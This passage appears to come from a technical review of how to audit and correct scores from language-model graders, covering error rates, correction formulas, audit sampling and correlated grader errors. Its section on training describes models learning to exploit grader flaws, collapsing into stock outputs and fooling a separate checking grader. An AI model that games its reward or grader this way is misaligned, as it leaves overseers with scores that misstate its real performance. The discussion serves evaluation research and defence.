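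Other evidence is closer to the coin-flip result. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 matched the majority of human labellers on 47% of outputs from GCG and 50% from PAIR. The GCG figures fit a sample of 100 outputs. Together with the other graders' results, they imply that Llama Guard 3 caught nearly all the harmful outputs but cleared only 9 of about 60 harmless ones. Wan and colleagues found that it cleared 98% of harmless outputs after the same kind of attack. About 40% of the outputs in *CourtGuard* were harmful, against 5% in Wan and colleagues' data, so the attacked models or the choice of outputs must have been quite different. *CourtGuard* also tested a system in which several copies of a 70-billion-parameter model discuss each output, and it matched the human majority on 87% of outputs from GCG and 90% from PAIR.

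The coin-flip result is therefore a poor estimate of how often graders err across all outputs, but it is a good reason to be cautious about attack success rates, which count only flagged outputs.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* also offers a subset of 41 requests that are easier to grade. Average accuracy on these was 70%, compared with 57% on all 100 requests according to the text, or 53% according to a figure caption. The researchers chose the 41 based on the graders' accuracy on the same labels, so some of the improvement is likely to be luck, and accuracy on fresh outputs would probably be lower.

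### When the grader supplies the training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader rewards some of them, and training makes answers like those more likely, in a cycle that repeats thousands of times.

A simple model shows how rare mistakes can take over. Suppose that 30% of a model's answers are correct and the grader passes 95% of them. Another 69% contain ordinary mistakes, and the grader passes 5% of those. The last 1% are wrong in a way that the grader always passes. In each round of training, let the share of each kind of answer grow or shrink in proportion to its pass rate:

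| Rounds of training | Pass rate | Truly correct | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 30% | 94% |
| 3 | 95% | 96% | 1% |
| 20 | 95% | 91% | 0% |
| 100 | 99% | 15% | 0% |

Ordinary mistakes disappear within a few rounds, and the model really improves. After that, incorrect answers that always pass slowly replace correct ones, which are at a small disadvantage because they sometimes fail. The pass rate never falls. An audit of 400 answers before training would have contained about four of these incorrect answers.

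Real training is more complicated, but Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 synthesis supports the main point. They conclude that the damage depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the model can learn to trigger those errors.

Some models can learn despite many random errors. Gupta and Joshi cite Lv and colleagues (2025), who reversed the rewards on 40% of questions while training Qwen2.5-7B. Its score on a mathematics test still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they reversed 30%. In a theoretical analysis by Rad and colleagues (2026), the speed of learning under random errors is proportional to J. Learning stops when J is 0, and the model gets worse when J is negative. Their experiments on computer code were consistent with this, except that false passes did more damage than false fails at the same J. With J at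 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were false passes and 16.0 when most were false fails, compared with 20.8 without errors.

Errors that a model can trigger are more dangerous. Egashira and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in a grader for arithmetic problems. A model trained with one flaw reached 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under the sound grader. With another flaw, accuracy stalled at 64%. A third flaw worked only half the time, and the model didn't learn to exploit it because the advantage was too small. The outcome also depended on how often the model triggered a flaw by chance before training, since training can only reinforce what the model already produces.

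Similar failures happen without planted flaws. When Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model against a language-model grader, 94% of the model's outputs ended up being the same stock phrase. In experiments by Li, Wu and Liu (2026), five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into outputs that contained no answer. But a model doesn't always find a grader's weaknesses. Zhang (2026) trained one on programming tasks whose tests passed some faulty programs. These false passes inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but they didn't become more common over 800 steps, and accuracy on separate tests didn't suffer.

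The clearest sign that errors become more concentrated comes from medical answers. Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a grader that checked answers against a list of criteria, and tracked the criteria that the model gained credit for during training. The undeserved share of this new credit grew from 39% to 65% with a weak grader, but showed no such trend with a strong one. Gupta and Joshi caution that nobody has directly measured how much audits on a fixed set of answers understate false passes during training.

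*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) shows that even very simple methods can find a grader's flaws. Ray built deliberately faulty checking programs and let an automated search try different answer templates. With the faulty mathematics checker, the search reached an average reward of 97%, but a stricter checker accepted only 15% of the answers. When the search used the stricter checker for its reward instead, that checker accepted 76%.

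### Fixes for graders used in training

The most direct fix is to repair the grader. Ray's faulty mathematics checker passed 83% of wrong answers. Adding one check reduced this to 23%, and adding a full set reduced it to zero on the test cases, though it could still pass wrong answers on new ones. However, a stricter checker might fail more correct answers when their formats are more varied. In a comparison of two existing checkers, both passed all 40 correct answers, and the stricter one passed none of the 60 wrong answers while the other passed 10. But the stricter checker could read only 76 of the 100 answers, compared with 90 for the other.

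Repairs have also worked on more realistic tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that Thaman (2026) cut the rate at which AI agents exploited their graders from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the agents' task success. In Zhang's programming experiment, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false passes.

Developers can also train a language-model grader on examples of its own mistakes. Li, Wu and Liu did this and reduced the average number of false passes in a training run from 655 to 42. This change also prevented all eight collapses they had seen across two datasets. But they then searched for new weaknesses and found some that made the improved graders pass 9% to 31% of wrong answers.

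Occasionally using a fully reliable grader only partly solves the problem. Egashira and colleagues found that using one every tenth step turned a permanent stall into a delay. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it every second step, and even then the model kept producing the answers that exploited the flaw.

A more accurate grader isn't necessarily much better for training. Gupta and Joshi cite xVerify, a grader far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker, which raised the trained model's score by only 0.8 points. But in a study by Yan and colleagues (2026), graders with an accuracy of 81% or less left the model worse than before training, while those with 92% or more improved it.

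Some researchers adjust the training signal for the grader's known error rates, much as the Rogan-Gladen correction adjusts a score. This method also assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass. It helped against random errors but failed when wrong answer keys matched the model's own mistakes. Nobody has tested it against errors that the model can learn to exploit.

The evidence for all these fixes is limited. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable errors during training, each on one task or a few models. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

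Evaluators can also keep the grader that produces the final score out of training. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public test of attacks and defences, forbids participants from using its scoring grader to develop their methods. This prevents direct optimisation against that grader, but two graders can share a weakness. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2026) in which a model was trained against graders that reason before giving a verdict. The model learned to produce outputs that also fooled the separate grader used to check the results. Its outputs won 90% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

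## Drawing a new audit sample from the workload

If the subject, the graded model or the way answers were selected has changed since the last audit, the evaluator has to measure the grader's error rates again. That takes new human labels, because the evaluator cannot tell from the grader's verdicts alone how often they are wrong.

### One pass rate and three unknowns

Take the earlier workload in which most of the new model's errors were subtle. The pass rate was 71.4% and the true score was 60%, but very different values would give the same pass rate:

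| True score | Sensitivity | Specificity | Rightly passed | Wrongly passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 56.5% | 54% | 17.4% | 71.4% |
| 84% | 85% | 100% | 71.4% | 0% | 71.4% |

If the true score is 60%, the grader passes nearly half of the wrong answers. If it is 84%, the grader passes none of them, and its only mistakes are failing some correct answers. An evaluator who knows only that the grader passed 7,140 of 10,000 answers cannot tell which is the case.

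Collecting more verdicts does not solve this. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that if nothing is assumed about how the graders' errors are correlated, the true score could be anything, regardless of the number of graders or repeated verdicts. Graders whose verdicts had nothing to do with the truth could have produced the same pattern of passes and fails. Assuming that correct answers pass at least as often as incorrect ones doesn't help, because both might pass equally often. A 95% confidence interval that was valid in all these cases would have to run from 0% to 100% at least nine times in ten.

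Knowing minimum values for the grader's sensitivity and specificity narrows the range of possible true scores. If sensitivity is at least a and specificity is at least b, the true score lies between (p + b − 1)/b and p/a. With a pass rate p of 71.4%, a sensitivity of at least 85% and a specificity of at least 50%, the true score is between 43% and 84%. But the evaluator needs labels to justify the minimum values, which must hold for the current workload.

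### Why more graders are a poor substitute for labels

Several graders' error rates can be estimated from their verdicts alone if their errors are independent once the true label is known. With three graders, the eight possible patterns of verdicts give seven independent frequencies, which is as many as there are unknowns (the true score and each grader's sensitivity and specificity). *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) sets out the solution, which also requires each grader to have a positive J. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies a related model to repeated verdicts from a single LLM. However, if a grader passes the same wrong answer every time, its verdicts look just like those on a correct answer.

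If the three graders are copies of one program, they share every error and always agree, so the method estimates that none of them makes errors and that the true score is 71.4%. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, the average error of the label-free method rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the graders' errors became more dependent. With human labels for a random 10% of the answers, the error stayed below 1 point throughout.

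Real graders share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people. The average correlation between two graders' errors was 0.39, and a standard formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of independent votes:

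effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

k is the number of graders and r is their average correlation. The result cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2.6 here, however many graders an evaluator adds. The nine graders' majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single grader was right on 71.8%. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent graders of the same quality would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Dawid-Skene, a method for estimating error rates from unlabelled verdicts, did slightly worse than majority vote on this set.

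Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagree on, which could explain some of the graders' shared errors. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people gave the same label, the nine graders were still worth only 2.7 independent votes.

Using the best models from different companies does not make their errors independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers where the better one was known. Each model was right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only as much information as 1.4 independent votes. Combining six leading models with five weaker open ones raised this figure to 3.8, although the majority was then right slightly less often (91.5% against 93.3%). The number of effective votes therefore does not predict a panel's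 accuracy. Calculating it also requires trusted labels, so it cannot replace them.

Some mistakes escape every grader. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 LLMs checked labels produced by other LLMs, and all 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid labels, so no voting rule could have caught those. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested LLMs as checkers of a grammar benchmark in which 5.5% of items were faulty. Several LLMs agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of items, slightly more than a panel of five people did. Yet they found only 9% to 20% of the faulty items, while a single person found 47%.

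### Choosing which answers to label

The evaluator first has to define the workload, which is the exact set of answers the score will describe. If a company generates ten answers to each question and submits one, an evaluator scoring the submitted answers should draw the audit sample from those, not from all ten. The definition should also specify the grader's version and prompt, and how to treat answers for which the grader gave no usable verdict.

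The next step is to draw answers from this workload at random. In a simulation of four AI agents, Ameur and colleagues compared this with reusing old error rates. The grader's errors depended on features of each agent's work, such as its length. Correcting every agent's score with the same two error rates left scores off by up to 24.5 points and did not rank the four agents correctly in any of the 250 runs. Randomly auditing each agent's own work gave estimates that were off by less than 0.3 points on average.

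Random sampling can still go wrong in two ways. An evaluator who adjusts the grader's prompt until the grader does well on the audit answers will underestimate its errors on other answers, so *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises tuning the grader on separate data. Labels that come in groups can also provide less information than the same number of independent labels. Suppose the evaluator labels five answers to each of 20 questions, and the grader's errors on the same question have a correlation of 0.3. The formula for effective votes gives 100/(1 + 4 × 0.3), so the 100 labels are worth about 45 independent ones. Labelling one answer to each of 100 questions avoids this loss.

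Stratifying means dividing the workload into groups and drawing a random sample from each. Dividing by model and by subject ensures that the audit includes enough answers from a new model or a small subject. Dividing by verdict is possible because the grader has already marked every answer. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) divide answers by the grader's confidence and can label more answers in the groups where the true label is harder to predict. Stratifying, combined with limits on the plausible error rates, cut the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative they tested, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

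Dividing an audit into too many groups means that it needs more labels. Ameur and colleagues tried to reuse old labels by dividing agents' runs into 48 groups by length, type of task and number of tool calls, and required at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures in a group. With 600 old labels, only 21% of the new runs fell into groups that met this requirement, and with 4,800, 80% did. Even then, the average error was about 8 points. Randomly auditing 12% of the new runs reduced it to about 2 points.

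### Hiding the grader's verdict

Labellers should not see the grader's verdict before they judge an answer, because people tend to accept suggestions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran an experiment with 410 paid annotators, who tagged quotes from community conversations with themes such as distrust of vaccines. GPT-4's tags had an average F1 score of 0.47 when measured against the majority of five unaided annotators, but 0.79 when measured against five annotators who had seen those tags. The suggestions saved no time. Schroeder and colleagues also point out that shared suggestions make annotators agree more, so high agreement between labellers is weak evidence of quality if they all saw the verdict.

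This was a subjective task for non-experts, and the effect may be smaller when a specialist checks a calculation. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), hiding an LLM's labels reduced agreement only slightly and made the work take about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing the labels. That check involved only two annotators.

A compromise is to reveal the model's output after the first judgement, as the annotation instructions in *WhoSaidIt* (2026) required. An expert then reviewed cases where people and models disagreed, and found some that the annotators had overlooked. In an audit with two possible verdicts, reviewing only the disagreements can raise the grader's measured agreement but never lower it, because nobody re-examines mistakes that the labeller and the grader share. The evaluator should therefore also send the reviewer a random sample of agreements, without marking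 which cases are agreements.

### An audit stratified by verdict

Suppose the evaluator labels 250 of the 7,140 passed answers and 200 of the 2,860 failed ones, drawing at random within each group:

| | In the workload | Labelled | Truly correct among those | Estimated correct in the workload | Estimated incorrect in the workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 7,140 | 250 | 189 (75.6%) | 5,398 | 1,742 |
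| Failed | 2,860 | 200 | 42 (21%) | 601 | 2,259 |
| Total | 10,000 | 450 | 231 | 5,999 | 4,001 |

The true score is the average of the two shares, weighted by how common each verdict is:

θ = 0.714 × 0.756 + 0.286 × 0.21 = 0.60

The estimated counts also give the error rates. Sensitivity is 5,398 of 5,999, or 90%, and specificity is 2,259 of 4,001, or 56.5%.

The evaluator has to weight the labels because failed answers make up 44% of the sample but only 29% of the workload. An unweighted count of the 450 labels would put the true score at 51%, sensitivity at 82% and specificity at 72%, and all three estimates would be wrong.

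This uses the same arithmetic as the earlier correction by precision, but the shares now come from the workload instead of an audit of another model. The evaluator therefore doesn't have to assume anything about how the grader's errors carry over from that model to the workload.

### What labelling only the passes leaves out

Evaluators sometimes save money by labeling only the answers that received one verdict, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* did with flagged outputs. In the example, labeling only the 250 passed answers would give the precision, 75.6%, but not the sensitivity or specificity, since any grader has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0% on a sample of answers it passed.

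Any number of the 2,860 unlabelled fails could be correct answers. If all were incorrect, the true score would be 54%, sensitivity 100% and specificity 62%. If all were correct, the true score would be 83%, sensitivity 65% and specificity 0%.

Labelling mostly outputs that the grader passed is nearly as risky. Medical researchers call the resulting error partial verification bias. According to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, it makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) describe a hypothetical 500 patients scanned for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Counting only the patients who had biopsies gives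 a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%. Scaling each group up to its full size gives a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 91%.

Weighting removes the bias, but the result still depends heavily on a few cases. If 2 rather than 5 of the 40 patients with normal scans had cancer, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%, and if none did, it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people that verified about 500 of them, mostly those with high test results. The study was about as precise as one of 100 people whose diagnoses were all verified. An evaluator who expects few mistakes among the fails still needs to label a good number of them.

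### How many labels to collect

Suppose the old audit measured a specificity of 84%, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of noticing if it has fallen to 56.5%. For a two-sided z-test of two proportions at the 5% level, with a pooled variance, the number of truly incorrect answers needed in each audit is

n = [1.96·√(2 × 0.7025 × 0.2975) + 0.842·√(0.84 × 0.16 + 0.565 × 0.435)]² / 0.275² = 42.2

which rounds up to 43. In the formula, 0.7025 is the average of the two specificities, 0.275 is the difference between them, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.842 from the 80% power. A continuity correction, which brings the z-test closer to Fisher's exact test, raises the number to 50.

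Only incorrect answers provide information about specificity, so the number of labels depends on how rare they are. A smaller fall also takes many more:

| Fall in specificity | Incorrect answers in each audit | Labels if 40% are wrong | Labels if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 84% to 56.5% | 43 | 108 | 860 |
| From 84% to 74% | 260 | 650 | 5,200 |

These label counts yield the required number of incorrect answers on average, so a random sample will often contain too few. For a 90% chance of finding at least 43, the evaluator needs about 125 labels if 40% of answers are wrong and about 1,030 if 5% are. If the old audit was larger, the evaluator needs fewer new labels. With 100 incorrect answers in the old audit, as the company had, about 24 in the new sample would be enough. Finding 24 takes, on average, roughly 60 labels if 40% of answers are wrong and 480 if 5% are.

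Sampling more fails finds more incorrect answers but does less to improve the estimate of specificity. Suppose that 5% of answers are wrong, sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 56.5%. A random sample of 860 answers would contain about 43 wrong ones. Labelling 430 passes and 430 fails would find about 110, but the estimate of specificity would be no more precise. That estimate depends on how common wrong answers are among the passes, and only about 11 of the 430 passes would be wrong.

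The right number of labels also depends on the audit's purpose. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) uses the grader to supplement human evaluation. The grader marks every answer, people mark a subsample, and the evaluator chooses the sizes of both sets to reach a target statistical power for the final comparison. Kim recommends collecting more human ratings for the kinds of answers where the grader predicts human ratings poorly.

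### Adapting the sample as labels come in

Lee and colleagues propose a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between truly correct and truly incorrect answers, to make the interval around the corrected score as short as possible. It starts with a pilot of, for example, ten answers of each kind. Suppose the grader passes nine of the ten correct answers and fails six of the ten incorrect ones. The rule adds one success and one failure to each count, which gives a sensitivity of 10/12, or 83%, and a specificity of 7/12, or 58%. The ratio of the two error rates is

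κ = (1 − 0.583) / (1 − 0.833) = 2.5

and the rule sets the ratio of incorrect to correct answers at

m0/m1 = (1/p − 1)·√κ = 0.40 × 1.58 = 0.63

With a budget of 200 labels, that means labeling 122 correct and 78 incorrect answers. A kind of answer gets more labels if it is more common or if the grader makes more errors on it.

The rule assumes that sensitivity and specificity are both close to 100%. In this example specificity is 56.5%, and the best split under the paper's variance formula is about 95 correct and 105 incorrect answers. The rule's split would make the interval about 4% longer than an equal split would. The rule works better when one kind of answer is rare. For example, with a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 70% and a true score of 90%, it would shorten the interval by about 16%.

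A bigger obstacle is that the evaluator must pick answers by their true label before anyone has labelled them. This is possible if trusted labels already exist, for instance from an answer key that the grader doesn't see. The evaluator can also write the wrong answers, but Han's warning about planted errors then applies. Gupta and Joshi cite a low false-pass rate of 2% for a mathematics grader, AceMath-7B-RM, but it was measured on deliberately corrupted answers. Otherwise the evaluator has to label random answers until there are enough of each kind. Finding 78 incorrect answers when 5% are wrong takes about 1,560 labels. By then the audit also contains nearly 1,500 correct answers, so the evaluator can no longer choose how to divide the labelling between the two kinds.

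Ameur and colleagues avoid this problem by allocating labels by features the evaluator can already see, such as the verdict, subject or length. A random pilot estimates the share of correct answers, m, in each visible group. In a second wave, an answer's chance of selection is proportional to √(m(1 − m)), which is largest where half of the answers are correct. Every answer keeps some minimum chance, and the estimate weights each label by the inverse of its chance of selection, so it stays unbiased even if the pilot's shares are wrong.

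A plain random sample is good enough for many audits, because the gain from labelling groups at different rates can be small. In the worked audit, the shares were 75.6% and 21%, which give values of 0.43 and 0.41, so the evaluator would label passes and fails at almost the same rate. In the simulation by Ameur and colleagues, labelling every group at the same rate gave a variance only about 8% above the best possible.

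### When the experts are unreliable

Small labelling errors do the most harm when one kind of answer is rare. Suppose that 5% of answers are wrong, and labellers mislabel 5% of both the correct and the incorrect ones. Half of the answers they call incorrect are then really correct. With a true sensitivity of 90% and a true specificity of 56.5%, the measured specificity would be

0.5 × 0.565 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 33%

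The true score would come out at 90.5% instead of 95%. If 40% of answers were wrong, the same labelling errors would lower the measured specificity only to 53%.

When two people independently label a random part of the sample, their disagreements help to estimate how often labellers err. But if both tend to make the same mistakes, they will disagree less often, and the labels will look more accurate than they are.

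A third person can settle disagreements without seeing the grader's verdict. When incorrect answers are rare, every answer that the first labeller called incorrect is also worth checking, because most of the labelling errors that distort specificity are among them. The evaluator should also check a random sample of the other answers, so that errors in either direction can be corrected.

Running a program or looking up a cited source may settle a question that two experts cannot, so adding more opinions is not always the best remedy. Similarly, for diagnoses that no single test can confirm, *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends combining several kinds of evidence by rules fixed in advance, with long-term follow-up and reviewers who don't see the result under test. It also warns against defining the true diagnosis partly by a test that the AI system uses as an input.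 For the same reason, an evaluator should not let the grader, or another LLM likely to share its errors, decide what the experts could not.

Some disagreements remain because the question has no single right answer. Lee and colleagues suggest that the evaluator may then need to define the score by the range of human judgements. The score could be, for example, the share of answers that most of a five-person panel would accept, or the average share of experts who would accept an answer. If exactly three of the five experts accept each answer, the first score is 100% and the second is 60%. The evaluator should choose between them before seeing the results.

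## Correcting the score and stating its uncertainty

Several formulas combine the few trusted labels from a fresh audit with the grader's thousands of verdicts. When the audit is a random sample of the workload, the formulas all give nearly the same score, but the largest margin of error is about twice the smallest.

### One audit, four estimates

In the workload of 10,000 answers, the grader's pass rate is 71.4%. The evaluator draws 200 of the 10,000 at random, and experts find 120 correct and 80 incorrect. The grader had passed 108 of the 120 correct answers and failed 45 of the 80 incorrect ones, so its sensitivity is 90%, its specificity is 56.25% and its J is 0.4625.

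The human labels alone put the true score at 120/200, or 60%. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives

θ = (0.714 + 0.5625 − 1) / 0.4625 = 59.8%

The grader passed 143 of the 200 audited answers, or 71.5%, which is 11.5 percentage points too high. Basic PPI subtracts those 11.5 points from the uncorrected score of 71.4%, giving 59.9%.

PPI++ starts from the human labels and adjusts them by part of the difference between the two pass rates:

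θ = θ_audit + λ(p − p_audit)

With λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels, and with λ = 1 it is basic PPI. Chen and colleagues show that the best λ is close to the share of passed answers that are correct minus the share of failed answers that are correct. Here that is 108/143 − 12/57, or 0.54, which shrinks to 0.53 because the workload is finite. The estimate is 0.60 + 0.53 × (0.714 − 0.715), or 59.9%.

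### The standard errors

A standard error is the typical size of the error that comes from having drawn one random sample and not another. Let n be the number of workload verdicts, m the number of audit labels, and m1 and m0 the numbers of correct and incorrect answers in the audit. For the human labels alone,

SE = √[θ(1 − θ)/m] = √(0.24/200) = 0.035

For Rogan-Gladen, in the form that Lee and colleagues give,

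SE = √[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1] / J

= √(0.000020 + 0.000498 + 0.000268) / 0.4625 = 0.061

The three terms are the uncertainties in the pass rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. The pass rate term contributes almost nothing, so running the grader on another 10,000 answers would barely reduce the total uncertainty.

For basic PPI, let e be the share of wrong verdicts in the audit (47 of 200) and g the gap between pass rate and true score (0.115). Then

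SE = √[p(1 − p)/n + (e − g²)/m] = √(0.000020 + 0.001109) = 0.034

If the score only has to describe these 10,000 answers, the pass rate has no sampling error, so the first term drops out and the result is 0.033.

For PPI++ with the best λ, let r be the correlation between verdicts and true labels, which is 0.50 here:

SE = √[θ(1 − θ)/m × (1 − r²·n/(n + m))] = √(0.0012 × 0.753) = 0.030

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. The last column gives the number of human labels that would be equally precise without a grader:

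| Estimate | Result | Standard error | 95% interval | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 60.0% | 3.5 points | 53% to 67% | 200 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 59.8% | 6.1 points | 48% to 72% | 65 |
| Basic PPI | 59.9% | 3.4 points | 53% to 66% | 213 |
| PPI++ | 59.9% | 3.0 points | 54% to 66% | 266 |

Rogan-Gladen does badly because it doesn't use the most useful fact in the audit, that 120 of 200 randomly chosen answers were correct. It uses the labels only to estimate the grader's error rates, then works backwards from the pass rate, and dividing by J more than doubles the error. This method makes sense when the audit comes from somewhere else and its share of correct answers isn't evidence of the workload's share, but it wastes two thirds of the labels when the audit is a random sample of the workload.

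Chen and colleagues prove that this ranking holds generally. In large random audits, PPI++ with the best λ is at least as precise as any other regular estimator based on the same verdicts and labels, basic PPI is less precise, and Rogan-Gladen is the least precise of the three unless the grader is perfect. Maximum likelihood, which estimates the true score, sensitivity and specificity by choosing the values that make the observed counts most probable, is as precise as PPI++. So is the correction by precision, which was the worst choice when the audit came from an older model. With labels from the workload itself, it gives 0.714 × 75.5% + 0.286 × 21.1%, or 59.9%.

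In simulations with 20 to 200 labels, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than basic PPI intervals. When the grader's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

Chen and colleagues found the same ranking on real data, using human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' responses. They treated a random 10% of the votes as the audit. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for basic PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen. But the 41 to 49 labels in an audit of that size would alone give an interval roughly 23 to 26 points wide, so the graders, whose J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, appear to have added no precision.

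### Intervals from small audits

The simple interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable when an audit contains few correct or few incorrect answers. If an audit contains only ten incorrect answers and the grader fails all of them, the formula puts its specificity at exactly 100%, with no uncertainty. Lee and colleagues avoid this for the Rogan-Gladen estimate by adding one success and one failure to the counts behind each error rate and shifting the centre of the interval slightly. For the audit of 200, the adjusted interval is 48% to 72%, the same as the simple interval after rounding. In simulations with 200 labels, the adjusted intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time at every true score tested. An interval around the raw pass rate almost never contained it, except close to the score at which the grader's two kinds of error cancel.

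PPI++ has a subtler problem. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced basic PPI with the promise of valid intervals whatever the quality of the predictions. Valid intervals can still be wide, and PPI++ was meant to ensure that they would never be wider than those from the labels alone. That guarantee holds only as the number of labels grows without limit. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out what happens with fewer. The evaluator has to estimate λ from the same scarce labels, and errors in λ add noise. With normally distributed scores and a very large workload, PPI++ beats the labels alone only if the correlation between verdicts and true labels exceeds

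1/√(m − 2)

or 1/√(m/2 − 2) with cross-fitting. In cross-fitting, the evaluator splits the labels in half, estimates λ on one half and the score on the other, swaps the halves and averages the two results. The second threshold is 0.35 with 20 labels, 0.21 with 50 and 0.10 with 200. It is only a rough guide for pass/fail verdicts, but the grader in the example, with a correlation of 0.50, is well clear of it.

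Mani and colleagues show that a grader whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth does little harm with cross-fitted PPI++. The variance is 11% higher than from the labels alone with 20 labels, and 1% higher with 200. A misleading interval is the greater danger. If the evaluator estimates λ and the score from the same labels without splitting them, the standard formula always gives a narrower interval than the labels alone, even when the estimate is worse. In an experiment on protein data, with 20 labels and a strong correlation of 0.81, these intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Cross-fitted intervals did better, so an evaluator with a few dozen labels should either cross-fit or report the score from the human labels alone.

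### Why a weak grader adds little

The value of a grader to a fresh audit depends on the correlation between its verdicts and the true labels. For pass/fail verdicts,

r² = J²·θ(1 − θ) / (p(1 − p))

In the example, r² is 0.25. A verdict changes the odds that an answer is correct, since 76% of passed answers are correct compared with 21% of failed ones, but most of the uncertainty about whether it is correct remains.

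With a very large workload, PPI++ needs 1 − r² times as many labels as a purely human evaluation of the same precision. Simplifying the standard errors above shows that Rogan-Gladen needs (1 − r²)/r² times as many. At a true score of 60%, these are the numbers of random labels that match the precision of 200 labels without a grader:

| Grader's sensitivity and specificity | PPI++ | Basic PPI | Rogan-Gladen |
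|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 56% | 150 | 185 | 594 |
| 90% and 84% | 90 | 103 | 164 |
| 90% and 95% | 59 | 65 | 84 |
| 95% and 95% | 39 | 42 | 49 |

The choice of formula hardly matters with a good grader, but with a weak one, Rogan-Gladen requires three times as many labels as estimating the score from the labels alone. Rogan-Gladen is better than using the labels alone only when r² is above one half. If half of the answers are correct and the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, this means both must be above about 85%.

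Lee and colleagues checked seven current models against this condition on response comparisons from Chatbot Arena. None met it, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, another set of response comparisons, so whether a model is worth using can depend on the task.

### A limit on how much labelling a grader can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can do better than this. However many verdicts the evaluator collects, they are worth at most as much as multiplying the number of human labels by

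1 / (1 − r²)

In the example, the multiplier is 1.34. The paper then shows that r² cannot exceed one half if the grader's agreement with the true labels is at least 50% and no higher than the graded model's true score. The multiplier is then at most two, so using the grader can at most halve the number of true labels needed.

The condition describes a grader that makes at least as many mistakes as the model it grades. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the grader fails all ten wrong answers and ten of the right ones. Its agreement is 90%, its specificity is 100% and its J is 0.89, but an answer it fails is as likely to be right as wrong. Here r² is 0.44, so using the grader is equivalent to having at most 1.8 times as many labels. As models improve, a grader has to become more accurate to remain as useful.

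High agreement doesn't guarantee that a grader's verdicts are useful here. If a model gets 95% of answers right and a grader passes a random 95% of all answers, agreement is 90.5% and the pass rate matches the model's accuracy on average. But the verdicts are unrelated to which answers are right, so they save no labels. The evaluator can't simply trust the pass rate either, because nobody would know it was right without checking.

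The theorem has several other conditions:

- True labels and verdicts are both pass or fail.
- The evaluator chooses the answers to label uniformly at random.
- The method is unbiased and makes no use of the questions or answers beyond the verdicts.

Relaxing the first condition helps a little. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to basic PPI and PPI++ with graders that report a probability, and generalise it to better graders. If the grader makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε below 1, the multiplier is at most 2/ε. In the example, the grader errs on 23.5% of answers and the model on 40%, so the limit is 3.4. The actual multiplier is only 1.34, so the general limit is a poor forecast of how much a particular grader will save.

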